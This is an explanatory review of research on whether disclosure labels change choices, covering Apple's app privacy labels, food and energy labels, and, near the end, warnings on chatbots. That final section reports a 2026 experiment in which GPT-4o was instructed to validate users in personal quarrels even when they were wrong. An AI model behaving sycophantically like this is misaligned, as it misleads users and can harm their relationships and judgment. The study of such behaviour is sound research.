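The results differ across countries. Apps that declared the most data lost about 20% in the United States and Canada and 12% in Britain, but had no clear loss in Germany, France, Italy, South Korea or Russia. But when Bian and colleagues looked only at the 1,284 apps popular in all ten countries they studied, French users reacted most strongly. The smaller sample makes these estimates imprecise, so the ranking of countries deserves little weight.

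The team also ran the calculation with false dates. They found no effect when they dated each label one or two years too early. They also found none when they used the date of the first update after December 14, 2019, which suggests that updates in general don't make iPhone versions fall behind.

### A much smaller estimate

Garg and Telang (2022), in *Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand*, followed the top 100 iPhone apps in each of 22 categories. They had no download figures, so they compared each app's rank in the 30 days before its label appeared with its rank in the 30 days after. Among free apps, each of the three label headings that declare data collection lowered an app's rank by about 0.5%, or a quarter of a place for an app ranked 50th. They found no significant change for paid apps.

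If downloads are roughly inversely proportional to rank, an app with all three headings would lose about 1.5% of its downloads, around a tenth of the estimate by Bian and colleagues. Garg and Telang point out that a fall from first place to second is very damaging, but it doubles the app's rank number, so such falls must be rare if the average change in rank is half a percent.

Ranks may understate the loss in downloads because they are relative. If labels reduced every weather app's downloads by a tenth, the ranking of weather apps would not change. A month may also be too short for users to notice the labels. But the study has no Android comparison, so it can't rule out other causes even for the small change it finds.

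Garg and Telang also conclude that developers who collect intrusive data time their updates strategically, but they write in one place that intrusive apps disclose sooner and in another that these apps disclose later. Their findings point in both directions. Shopping and social media apps got their labels sooner than photo and productivity apps, while the apps that declared contact details and user identifiers took longest.

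Bian and colleagues rely on label dates being unrelated to anything else that affects downloads, so strategic timing in either direction would be a problem for them. Discussing their paper at a seminar, the economist Ginger Zhe Jin (2023) asked whether developers of intrusive apps had delayed their updates or switched their priority to Android users. Bian and colleagues found much the same loss when they left out apps labelled more than two months late, and when they used December 14, 2020 as the date for every app. These checks address delay reasonably well, but they don't address a developer moving its advertising budget to Android, because the iPhone version would then fall behind even if nobody had read its label.

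### What people make of the labels

Apple's store puts the privacy label below the ratings and reviews on an app's page. In 2022, Lorrie Cranor complained that neither Apple's nor Google's labels were prominently placed and that the labels used confusing terms, according to IAPP's *Mobile app privacy 'nutrition labels' often 'inconsistent' with app privacy notices*. Few users seem to think about privacy when they discuss apps. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (Xiang, Pei and Yue, 2025) cites an analysis of 287 million reviews in Google's store, less than 1% of which concerned privacy.

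The most useful number would be the share of people who look at a label unprompted before they install an app. Experiments don't measure this, because the researchers show participants the labels. The experiments are better evidence of what people understand once they look.

Xiang and colleagues built copies of Google Play pages for two dating apps and two news apps. They showed 190 Americans an app's Data safety section, a shortened version of its privacy policy, and its list of permissions, and asked the same questions after each. Participants found the Data safety section the easiest to use and the policy the most informative, while the permission list made them worry most about the app's overall risks. Help Net Security's *Google Play Store's privacy practices still confuse Android users* reports that people took in the Data safety section with almost no effort, but guessed at what it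 left out and assumed the app collected more data than it might. Many also wrongly believed that they had to grant every permission on the list, so their worry is poor evidence that they understood it.

Much of the trouble with Apple's labels comes from their vocabulary. Balash, Ali and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,505 people for *I would not install an app with this label* and found that they struggled with "track", "linked", "diagnostics" and "identifiers", and confused Contacts (the address book) with Contact Info (the user's own details). App developers make some of the same mistakes when they fill in the form. Xiang and colleagues summarize interviews with 24 iPhone users, which found that the labels improved understanding for nearly half of them, but that the structure was confusing and unconnected to the settings that control an app's access. Google's later design didn't solve these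 problems. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), an interview study of both designs, reports difficulties among both Android and iPhone users. Even people who understand a label may not find what they want in it. Alsahdi and colleagues cite research in which the labels left over half of users' privacy questions unanswered.

People do react to privacy labels when shown one. In the survey, each participant saw three pieces of a label, such as "Location" under "Data Used to Track You", and rated how each would change their willingness to install a social media or note-taking app. Most pieces made people less willing, especially those about tracking, financial information, browsing history and sensitive information. Only "Data Not Collected" consistently made people more willing.

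In the survey, people were "304 times more likely" to report being less willing to install an app that tracked them with sensitive information. This is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread. Multiplying odds of 1 to 10 (a 9% chance) by 304 gives about 30 to 1 (a 97% chance). That is a very strong reaction, but nobody was actually installing anything, and people saw each piece of the label without the rest to dilute its effect. The researchers suggest treating the results as a possible upper bound on real behavior, and their own survey gives a good reason to do so. About 62% of those asked about a social media app were at least somewhat concerned about its use of their data, compared with 34% for a note-taking app, yet 88% had installed a social media app and only 49% a note-taking app.

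### Can so few readers cause a 14% loss?

The share of would-be users an app loses because of its label is the share who read the label multiplied by the share of those readers who decide against the app. A loss of 14% therefore requires at least 14% of would-be users to read the label, even if every reader decides against the app. If a quarter of readers do, 56% of would-be users must have read it, which seems far too high for a notice that appears below the reviews and uses terms many people don't understand.

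The 14% loss in downloads is an average over apps, in which a small game counts as much as Instagram. Since the most popular apps lost less, the loss in total downloads must have been smaller. Bian and colleagues describe total downloads in the two stores as following a "strikingly similar trajectory" from January 2020 to July 2021, a period that includes more than seven months of labels.

A small loss can also grow, because an app that loses a few downloads slips in the store's rankings, where fewer people see it. Press coverage could also put off people who never saw a label. Either effect would fit Bian and colleagues' finding that apps that declare tracking kept falling further behind in the weeks after their labels appeared. The researchers attribute this to growing awareness of the labels, but another change that affected iPhone apps a few months later could also have produced a slowly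 growing loss.

### Apple's tracking prompt

On April 26, 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. The request appears in a pop-up that users must answer. By February 2022, only 18% of the people asked had agreed, according to figures that Bian and colleagues cite.

For an app labelled in mid-December 2020, nearly half of the weeks after the label in their data also come after the prompt. Jin asked how much of the labels' apparent effect was due to the prompt. People see the prompt only after opening an app, so it can't have put them off installing that app for the first time, but it could have made them warier of the next one. The prompt also made it harder for advertisers to tell which advertisement had led to an installation, so developers would have found advertisements less useful for winning new users on iPhones,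 while nothing had changed on Android.

The larger losses among tracking apps could be due to either the labels or the prompt, since both would affect the same apps. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports on a study in which developers shifted toward charging users after the prompt was introduced, especially for apps that declare tracking. *Behind Privacy Labels* (Gao, Gu and Liu, 2025) treats the two policies as one in its theoretical model because they are so closely linked.

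Some evidence suggests that the prompt does not explain the whole loss. In the raw figures for apps that declare tracking or a lot of data, the iPhone share of downloads falls immediately after the label appears, and most of these labels appeared months before the prompt arrived in April. Garg and Telang still find a small loss in a comparison that ends 30 days after each label appears, which is before the prompt for any app labelled before late March. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) also found that developers adapted to the prompt and the market as a whole remained stable, though many apps could still have had fewer downloads.

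Bian and colleagues discuss the prompt only in relation to share prices. Shares in companies with apps had been steady before the prompt took effect and fell by 2–3% in the following month. They interpret this as a sign that investors respond once data collection becomes conspicuous. They also repeated their download analysis with many different samples, but none excludes the weeks after April 26, which would have been the obvious way to test whether the prompt affected the result.

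Jin pointed out that if labels hurt developers so much, developers should have been collecting less data to get better ones. But in an average month, only 0.09% of the apps removed tracking from their labels, while 0.27% added it. Bian and colleagues infer that changing an app's data practices is expensive. That may be true, but the simpler explanation is that most developers had not noticed any loss they could blame on the label.

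Apple's labels probably did keep some new users away from tracking apps in early 2021. The 14% is best read as the combined effect of the labels, the prompt and perhaps developers' own decisions about where to advertise. Bian, Ma and Tang (2025) registered an experiment, *The Demand for Data Privacy*, that could help separate these effects. It would show 3,000 people the same invented app with a long privacy policy, a label or a tracking prompt, and measure which they understand and whether they would download the app. The registration, last updated in May 2025, contains no results.

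### How a false label wins customers

Bian and colleagues sorted apps by what their labels declared and did not check what data the apps sent. An app that tracked its users but carried a Data Not Collected label would have been counted among the apps with no significant loss. The loss they found therefore came from declaring data collection rather than from collecting data.

Imagine two weather apps, Drizzle and Cumulus, that would each gain 10,000 users a week if there were no labels. Both sell their users' locations to the same advertising network. Drizzle's developer declares this, but Cumulus's developer falsely ticks "Data Not Collected". Suppose the disclosure puts off 10% of Drizzle's would-be users, which is close to the extra loss of downloads among apps that declare tracking. If half of those 1,000 people install Cumulus instead, Drizzle gains 9,000 users that week and Cumulus gains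 10,500.

The 500 people who switched did exactly what the labels are for. They read one, disliked it and chose a competitor, which sells their location anyway. The honest developer paid for their caution and the dishonest one was rewarded for it. If people who find no clean label simply install neither app, the weekly gains in all four cases are:

| | Cumulus declares tracking | Cumulus hides it |
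|---|---|---|
| **Drizzle declares tracking** | Drizzle 9,000, Cumulus 9,000 | Drizzle 9,000, Cumulus 10,500 |
| **Drizzle hides it** | Drizzle 10,500, Cumulus 9,000 | Drizzle 10,000, Cumulus 10,000 |

Each developer gains more users by hiding its tracking than by disclosing it, whatever its rival does. The size of this advantage depends on the assumed 10%, but the advantage exists as long as some people avoid tracking and nobody verifies the labels. It also grows as more people read labels, so without verification, a campaign to make users pay more attention to them would increase the reward for lying.

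False labels also hurt developers that collect nothing. Suppose that four of ten weather apps collect nothing and six track their users, but two of those six claim the label "Data Not Collected" anyway. Six apps then carry the label, and a third of them carry it falsely. A user who has read about the audits would be right to trust the label less, but cannot tell which four apps are honest. The developers of those four have given up advertising income, while any other developer can claim the same label without doing so.

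Privacy labels can favour some developers even when every developer fills them in honestly. According to *The death of privacy policies* (2024), an article on how app stores shape compliance with European data protection law, the labels' design favours developers that offer many apps and can process data across their own services.

Developers' behavior suggests that the temptation to publish false labels is real but not overwhelming. Of the label changes that Alsahdi and colleagues recorded over several years, about 42% added tracking to the label, and another 27% replaced "Data Not Collected" with a disclosure that the app collected some data. Developers who expected to lose a seventh of their new users are unlikely to have volunteered these changes. Some probably worried more about Apple than about losing customers, since the changes became more frequent after Apple announced new rules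 in 2023 on what third-party code must disclose.

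## What nutrition and energy labels do to buyers and manufacturers

Researchers have tested food and energy labels in randomized trials and traced their effects in the sales records of a national supermarket chain, so they know more about these labels than about privacy labels. A label can lead buyers to pick a different product, or lead the manufacturer to change the product to get a better label, which also benefits people who never read labels. In most of the studies of real purchases, buyers changed their choices only a little. Manufacturers' responses ranged from almost nothing to changing nearly every product in a category.

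### Food labels in laboratories and supermarkets

In 2016, the French government was choosing between four designs for an official nutrition label on the front of food packets:

- Nutri-Score gives the food a single grade from A to E, on a colored scale that starts at green.
- SENS puts the food in one of four colored classes and advises how often, or in what quantity, to eat it.
- Nutri-Couleurs lists the energy, fat, sugars and salt in a portion and colors each figure green, amber or red, like the British "traffic light" label.
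- Nutri-Repère, which industry groups backed, gives the same figures with bars showing their share of an adult's daily needs, but has no color code.

The health authorities asked researchers to test the designs in real shops, and Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues report the results in *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases*. The researchers randomly chose 60 supermarkets from three chains, used each label in ten of them, and left 20 without labels. Research assistants stuck 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products in four categories: breads, pastries, canned meals, and fresh prepared foods such as pizzas. The researchers analyzed 1.67 million purchases by about 172,000 loyalty-card holders, comparing six weeks in autumn 2016 with the same weeks of 2015.

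Nutri-Score did best of the four labels, increasing purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14%. It had no clear effect on purchases of the other two thirds or of unlabeled products. Shoppers had bought few of the healthiest products to begin with, so the 14% increase amounts to roughly one extra purchase for every 48 shoppers in each category over six weeks. The overall nutritional quality of the labeled food people bought improved by 2.5%, a change too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Nutri-Couleurs increased purchases of the healthiest third by 8%, and the other two labels had essentially no effect.

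These effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Dubois and colleagues describe one such study, by Crosetto and colleagues (2020), in which people shopped for their households from a paper catalog of 290 products. The experimenters then unexpectedly asked them to shop again from the same catalog with labels added. All the labels improved people's choices. The participants had a reason to choose seriously, because they had to buy a random selection of what they chose. The gap is therefore more likely to come from differences in attention than from careless choices in the laboratory. Someone who sees the same catalog again with labels added will look at the labels, while a shopper who has bought the same bread for years may not look at the packet.

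Calorie counts on menus also appear to have less effect in restaurants than in experiments. Dubois and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, in which people who saw the counts ordered 18 fewer calories per meal in laboratory and online studies. In restaurants they ordered only eight fewer, a reduction that could be due to chance. Experiments that put a label in front of people, including most of those on privacy labels, may therefore overstate how well it will work in practice.

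The French trial may understate what a permanent label would do. Because manufacturers could refuse the label, only about a third of the products in the four categories carried one, and shoppers couldn't compare everything on the shelf. Ten weeks was also too short for manufacturers to change their recipes, so the trial measured only the effect on shoppers' choices, although it measured that well.

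The evidence on calorie counts is less settled. In *Energy (calorie) labelling for healthier selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, the medical evidence network Cochrane notes that there is still no consensus on whether calorie labels lead to healthier choices, although parts of North America, Europe and Australasia already use them. In *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues tested both kinds of label on drinks in an online shop. They found no evidence that health warnings reduced the amount of alcohol people bought, and some evidence that calorie labels reduced the number of calories they bought. They advise considerable caution because theirs was the first study of how calorie labels affect actual purchases of alcohol.

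### Energy labels that give the wrong figure

Energy labels have an advantage over food labels because the buyer's benefit is money. In the United States, major appliances must carry a yellow EnergyGuide label with an estimated yearly running cost. The estimate uses a national average electricity price and national average usage, so it can be far off for a particular buyer. Davis and Metcalf (2014), in *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, calculate that a medium-sized window air conditioner costs $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida. Using national averages, they get about $157.

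Suppose that a more efficient model costs $50 extra and uses 10% less electricity. Davis and Metcalf estimate that buyers value a saving of $1 a year over the machine's 12-year life at about $1 ÷ 0.174, or $5.75, today. The efficient model is then worth:

| Running cost the buyer considers | Saving per year | Value over 12 years | Worth $50 extra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National label, $157 | $15.70 | $90 | yes |
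| Actual cost in Florida, $316 | $31.60 | $182 | yes |
| Actual cost in Washington, $28 | $2.80 | $16 | no |

A buyer in Washington who trusts the national label would pay $50 for a benefit worth $16. If the efficient model cost $120 more, the same label would lead a buyer in Florida to reject a machine worth the money.

To find out how much this matters, Davis and Metcalf ran an online experiment with 2,440 Americans. Each participant made three imaginary purchases, choosing every time from three air conditioners that differed only in price and running cost. Half of the participants saw labels with national figures, and the other half saw figures for their own state. The second group paid $3.44 more on average for their machines, but would have spent $2.36 less a year on electricity. Their lifetime cost changed by

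$3.44 − ($2.36 ÷ 0.174) = −$10.12,

which is a saving of about $10 per machine. It was nearly $7 in the states where air conditioning is cheapest to run and about $23 in those where it is most expensive.

The state labels hardly changed the average efficiency of the machines people chose, because buyers chose more efficient machines in states where electricity was expensive and less efficient ones where it was cheap. A study that measured only average efficiency would have missed most of the benefit.

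Right after the experiment, most participants couldn't say whether the labels had used national or state prices. They had taken the figure at face value, which is why a better figure led to better choices. So they would probably have followed a wrong figure just as readily. The experiment's main weakness is that nobody bought anything, and Davis and Metcalf acknowledge that participants may have paid more attention to the labels than they would in a shop.

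### Car buyers who had the facts and didn't use them

*Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) reports two experiments with people shopping for cars. In seven Ford dealerships, research assistants using tablets asked customers which cars they were considering, how far they drove and what they expected to pay for fuel. Half of the customers then saw what each car would cost them in fuel, per year and over the time they planned to own it, along with equivalents such as 182 gallons of milk or 8.7 tickets to Hawaii. The second experiment gave similar information to car shoppers online, who had to answer a quiz question about it correctly before continuing. Months later, the researchers asked participants what they had bought, and got answers from 375 buyers in the dealership experiment and 1,489 in the online one.

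The information had no detectable effect on the average fuel economy of the cars. With 90% confidence, the researchers ruled out an increase of more than 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 in the online one. When they weighted the samples to resemble all American new-car buyers, the limits rose to 3.14 and 0.62, so the dealership result is much less conclusive nationally.

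Only 47% of the buyers at the dealerships and 33% of those online had correctly reported which of their two favorite cars used less fuel, although the difference in fuel costs averaged $523 a year at the dealerships and $245 online. But buyers didn't consistently overestimate or underestimate these costs. At the dealerships, the typical customer overestimated the fuel cost of their first choice by 20%, while the typical online shopper got it about right. If some people overestimate what they would save with an economical car and others underestimate it, accurate information moves their choices in opposite directions and the average stays the same. This happened with the air conditioners. The car study may therefore have missed some buyers who ended up with a car that suited them better.

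Forgetting is another possible explanation. Right after seeing the information, online shoppers leaned slightly toward the more fuel-efficient of their two favorite cars. But they also rated fuel economy as less important than the control group did, and would have paid $92 less for an extra five miles per gallon. When researchers asked again four to 18 months later how much people valued fuel economy, the difference between the groups had disappeared. These buyers gained little from additional information, but new cars in the United States have had to display their fuel economy since 1977, so the experiments don't show what would happen without any label.

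The research received funding from an alliance between Ford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A carmaker would welcome its conclusion that ignorance alone can't justify American fuel-economy standards. Ford had no control over the analysis, and the researchers registered the experiment publicly.

### Buyers who follow the star

American appliances can also carry the Energy Star mark, which shows that a product met a requirement but gives no figures. The Environmental Protection Agency sets the requirement, and manufacturers decide whether to apply. Before April 2008, a full-size refrigerator qualified if it used at least 20% less electricity than the legal limit for its type.

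The mark is meant for people who won't work through the yellow label, but people who would otherwise have read the label might rely on the mark instead. *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (Houde, 2018) estimates how many buyers rely on each, using about 137,000 refrigerator purchases by homeowners at a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011. Houde couldn't observe what buyers read, so he inferred it from changes in sales. Buyers who compare running costs should respond to local electricity prices. Buyers who rely on the mark should respond when a refrigerator loses it, even though the refrigerator itself hasn't changed. Buyers who ignore energy should respond to neither. In 2008, 674 of the retailer's 1,483 models lost the mark when the agency revised its requirement.

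| Household income | Compared running costs | Relied on Energy Star | Ignored both | Extra that Energy Star followers would pay for the star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| Over $100,000 | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The last column is the amount beyond the value of the electricity that a certified refrigerator saves on average. Some of these buyers may be paying to help the environment. Others may believe that a certified refrigerator is better in ways unrelated to the star, such as lasting longer. Houde's data can't separate these two motives.

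Houde estimates that if Energy Star disappeared and manufacturers kept selling the same refrigerators, buyers would be better off by a few dollars each. Some would start comparing running costs, and their savings would slightly outweigh the losses of those who stopped considering energy at all. This small difference comes from a complicated model, so it is weak evidence that the label is harmful, but it does suggest that a simple label can replace better information as well as add to it. In a simpler model that treats all buyers in an income group alike, the label is worth only $30 to $57, so the high amounts in the table depend on the assumption that buyers fall into three types.

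### What Chile's warnings did to breakfast cereal

In June 2016, Chile became the first country to require warnings on all kinds of processed food. A packet must carry a warning, such as "High in sugar", for each limit its contents exceed. For solid foods, the first limits were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams, with separate limits for salt and saturated fat.

*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied the effect on breakfast cereals, using purchases by 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer, from May 2015 to March 2018. Of the 94 cereals in the data, 55 got at least one warning. Sales of these cereals fell by 26.4% relative to the others and stayed down until the end of the data.

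A relative fall counts each switch twice, because a customer who changes cereals lowers one group's sales and raises the other's. If the two groups started with equal sales and everyone who left a labeled cereal bought an unlabeled one, a relative fall of 26.4% would mean that labeled sales fell by about 15% and unlabeled sales rose by the same amount. That is still a far stronger response than shoppers showed in the French supermarkets.

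The warnings worked mainly by surprising people. The researchers asked 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time, to guess the sugar and calories in each cereal. Cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to unlabeled ones. Those that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first but recovered within about six months.

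Manufacturers had begun to change their recipes by the time the researchers collected the cereals' nutrition tables again in 2018. The average sugar content, weighted by sales before the law, had fallen by 11.5%, from 21.5 to 19.1 grams per 100 grams, and the average calorie content had fallen by 2.8%. This reformulation benefits even people who never notice the labels, because they eat less sugar when their usual cereal contains less.

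To separate the effect of changed choices from that of changed recipes, Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market and ran it in three stages, giving manufacturers more freedom each time. They expressed the benefit to buyers, including better health, in dollars per person per year:

| What the model allows | Benefit to buyers |
|---|---|
| Buyers respond to the warnings, but prices and recipes stay the same | $0.27 |
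| Manufacturers can also change their prices | $0.25 |
| Manufacturers can also change their recipes | $0.46 |

The price changes cost buyers two cents, because manufacturers charged more for unlabeled cereals once demand for them rose. The new recipes then added 21 cents, or nearly half of the final benefit. The 21 cents is net of the higher prices buyers paid because the healthier recipes cost more to make.

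The amounts are small partly because the average customer spent only $25 a year on cereal at Walmart. But the warnings also achieved only 8% of the benefit that, in the model, would come from buyers knowing exactly what was in every cereal. The split between choices and recipes also depends partly on the model's assumption that manufacturers keep the taste the same when they change a recipe. If the healthier cereals tasted worse, reformulation would be worth less than 21 cents.

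### Why manufacturers changed yogurt but not cookies

Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, extended the research to all the food Walmart's customers bought. After the warnings appeared, people bought 9% less sugar and 6% fewer calories per dollar spent on food, and these reductions lasted through the two years of data that followed. When the researchers repeated the calculation as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe, sugar and calories still fell, but by less, so changes in both shoppers' choices and manufacturers' recipes contributed.

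The whole country got the warnings at the same time, so these figures compare Chile before and after the law, without a similar group of shoppers who never saw the labels. The law also banned selling labeled products in schools and advertising them to children under 14. Those bans or a general change in tastes could explain some of the 9%, but the drop was sharp and came when the warnings arrived, so a gradual change in tastes probably doesn't explain most of it.

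Reformulation varied widely between foods. Manufacturers changed nearly all the yogurts that had been above the limit, but only 5% of the cookies that had faced a label. In yogurt or juice, a manufacturer can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener and keep the taste. In a cookie, sugar also provides bulk, so a cookie made with a sweetener instead may crumble. Coca-Cola reformulated regular Fanta and regular Sprite in 2017 to remove their sugar warning.

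App developers have so far responded more like cookie makers, and few have dropped tracking to get a better label. Removing tracking software is technically much easier than baking a cookie without sugar, but it can cost a free app much of its advertising income.

The most detailed evidence on reformulation comes from Chile, but researchers have studied it in other countries too. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 review, found 39 articles on how the food industry responded to 13 label designs. More than half of the articles concerned Australia and New Zealand, which leaves much less evidence about manufacturers elsewhere.

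### Stopping just inside the threshold

A label with a threshold gives manufacturers a reason to reach the threshold but no reason to go further. Chile's first sugar limit was 22.5 grams per 100 grams, so the manufacturer of a hypothetical cereal with 24 grams could avoid the warning by removing two grams. The manufacturer of a cereal with 40 grams would have to remove almost half the sugar, so it would probably keep the recipe and accept the warning. Removing ten grams would help its customers' health more than the other manufacturer's two-gram cut, but the cereal would still carry the same warning.

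Most of the Chilean cereals that dropped below a limit stayed close to it, a pattern economists call bunching. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, and eight of those were right at the limit. Of the 27 above the sugar limit, nine had dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams.

Bunching also makes the label less informative, because when many cereals sit just under the limit, the lack of a warning is a weaker sign that a cereal is low in sugar. In the cereal model, the average sugar content of unlabeled cereals rose as sweeter ones joined them. This more than canceled the benefit of the lower-sugar recipes, and the gain from reformulation came from calories instead. Shoppers may not have noticed, since interviews suggested Chileans were unaware that products might sit just below the limits.

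These studies take nutrient contents from the tables on the packets, which manufacturers write themselves. Some of the bunching could therefore come from manufacturers changing what they reported without changing the food, just as developers can improve a privacy label without changing the app. Barahona and colleagues estimate from prices that cereals that moved to the limit became about three cents per 100 grams more expensive to produce, which suggests that most of the recipes did change. Reporting a false figure is also risky because regulators can test cereals in a laboratory.

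Energy Star creates the same incentive for appliances. Suppose a refrigerator must use no more than 400 kilowatt-hours a year to earn the star. A manufacturer whose model uses 410 has a strong reason to save another ten, because some buyers would pay hundreds of dollars extra for the star. Buyers who rely on the star wouldn't notice a further reduction from 400 to 350, because in Houde's model they treat all certified refrigerators as equally efficient. Only buyers who compare running costs would reward that improvement, which saves about $6 a year at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. Manufacturers therefore gain less from exceeding the star's requirement when more buyers rely on it.

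Regulators can respond by moving the threshold. The Environmental Protection Agency revises its requirements periodically and usually announces the change a year ahead. Chile announced three stages of limits at the outset, and the stricter ones followed in 2018 and 2019. Manufacturers bunched at each new limit in the foods that were cheap to reformulate.

The best threshold also depends on whether only buyers respond to the label or manufacturers do too. In a version of the cereal model that considers only sugar, a limit of 16.5 grams per 100 grams is best if recipes can't change, because it sorts the existing cereals most usefully for buyers. If manufacturers can reformulate, the best limit is 8.5 grams, which benefits buyers 20% more than a limit of 16.5 would. A regulator who considers only how the label informs buyers would therefore set the limit too high.

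A sugar tax avoids bunching because manufacturers pay for every gram, however far a product is from any limit. In the same model, the best tax reduces sugar intake by 31% more than labels do. But people who know a cereal is sugary and still like it also have to pay the tax, and the overall benefit to consumers is about 30% smaller than with the best label.

### Numbers, grades, warnings and pass marks

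*Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a 2021 review of 156 studies, compares several food label formats. It is a network meta-analysis, which can compare two labels never tested side by side if studies have tested each against a common alternative, such as no label. Nutrient warnings, like Chile's, multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.61. Health warnings, which name a disease or other harm, multiplied them by 1.65, and traffic lights by 1.5. If half of all shoppers would choose the healthier product without a label, these ratios imply that 78% would with nutrient warnings, 62% with health warnings and 60% with traffic lights. Nutri-Score multiplied the odds of choosing a less healthy product by 0.66, which would reduce the share of shoppers choosing one from 50% to 40%.

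No supermarket has recorded an increase close to the one from 50% to 78%. Given the 17-fold gap in the French trial, the order of the formats is more believable than the size of the effects. The trial gives some support for the order, since Nutri-Score ranked first and Nutri-Couleurs second, ahead of the other two formats, in both the catalog experiment and the supermarkets.

Policymakers may still rely on estimates of how much labels change purchases. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a 2025 modeling study for England, assumes that people would buy 6.5% less energy from packaged food with traffic lights and 12.9% less with nutrient warnings. It takes these figures from a network meta-analysis and, for lack of evidence, assumes that the effects never fade. In Chile, which uses nutrient warnings, calories bought per dollar fell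 by only 6%, even including the effect of reformulation. The Chilean figure also covers fresh food, so the two measures aren't quite the same, but the English assumption looks optimistic.

Each format also gives manufacturers a different incentive:

| Format | Example | Effect on buyers | When a maker gains most by improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Nutri-Repère, EnergyGuide | No clear effect in French supermarkets; more accurate figures improved imaginary purchases | At any level, if buyers read the figures |
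| Colored numbers | Nutri-Couleurs | Purchases of the healthiest third up 8% | When a nutrient is close to a better color |
| Graded scale | Nutri-Score | Purchases of the healthiest third up 14% | When the product is close to a better grade |
| Warning | Chile's labels | Labeled cereals down 26% relative to unlabeled ones | When the product is just over the limit |
| Pass mark | Energy Star | 10% to 21% of refrigerator buyers relied on it | When the product has almost qualified |

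Numerical labels can reward manufacturers for any improvement, but the reward is small because few buyers use the numbers. Buyers respond more strongly to warnings and pass marks, but these reward a manufacturer only when its product crosses a single threshold. A graded scale such as Nutri-Score is a compromise. Its five grades have four boundaries, so a manufacturer is more likely to have one within reach, and therefore a reason to improve even a product that would never escape a warning. The French trial could not test this because manufacturers had no time to respond.

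### When labels worked

The same label can affect sales of some products much more than others. In Chile, sales of labeled cereals fell by about 26% relative to unlabeled ones. The drop was about 10% for soft drinks, and there was no noticeable change for candy. In the 2025 study, Barahona and colleagues attribute much of this to what people already knew. People's guesses about the sugar in soft drinks correlated closely with the actual amounts (0.94), since people know the difference between regular and diet, so a warning on a regular cola tells them very little. Their guesses about the calories in cereals were poor (a correlation of 0.23).

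Shoppers also need a close substitute to switch to. Chileans switched from one cereal to another, but the researchers found no sign that they switched from cereal to eggs, or from soft drinks to water. In France, the effects were largest for fresh prepared foods, where the healthiest and least healthy products differ most, and smallest for breads, which are similar. A badly placed threshold can also leave shoppers without a healthier choice to identify, by putting a warning on virtually every product in a category or on virtually none. Among the foods at Walmart in Chile, 59% of spending went to such categories.

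The information must also matter enough to buyers to be worth the effort of using it. Refrigerator buyers were more likely to compare running costs where electricity is expensive. They were less likely to do so when refrigerator prices varied widely, presumably because they had more to gain from comparing prices. Nearly all participants in the air-conditioner experiment had an easier task than either group of refrigerator buyers, since the machines did not differ in any other way.

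Manufacturers change a recipe in response to a label mainly when the change is cheap, the label's threshold is within reach, and enough customers would otherwise leave. Yogurt met all three conditions, but cookies were too expensive to change. A minority of customers who read labels can be enough, since a manufacturer that changes a recipe for them usually changes it for everyone.

A disclosure can meet most of these conditions and still not change what people buy. The car buyers had close substitutes, hundreds of dollars a year at stake, and figures calculated for them personally, and many hadn't known which of their favorite cars used less fuel. On average, they still bought the same kinds of cars as other buyers. They saw their figures once, often weeks or months before signing a contract, whereas a cereal shopper sees the warning on the packet while choosing and can act on it again a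 few weeks later. Car buyers also care about many other qualities in a car they will drive for years.

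## Whether AI safety disclosures would change what users choose

Car buyers who learned what each car would cost them in fuel bought much the same cars as other buyers. A safety disclosure gives chatbot users far less help in choosing than a dollar figure does, and nobody seems to have measured how disclosures affect chatbot sales. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people saw warnings or chose between imaginary products, and from two controversies in early 2026 that gave users a reason to leave.

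### Warnings on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Some legislators want companies to warn people about it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning would help. Each of the 2,610 participants talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o about a quarrel from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified.

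One group saw no label. The other three each saw a banner that stayed above the chat throughout:

- a plain notice, "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same warning, plus a sentence about the harm this does to people's relationships and well-being

The plain notice had no detectable effect, but both warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less. Moral trust, which the researchers measured separately from trust in the chatbot's performance, fell by 0.18 standard deviations with the shorter warning and 0.16 with the longer one. A random person who saw the shorter warning would report less moral trust than a random person who saw no label about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. Willingness to use the chatbot again fell by 0.15 standard deviations with the shorter warning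 and 0.11 with the longer one.

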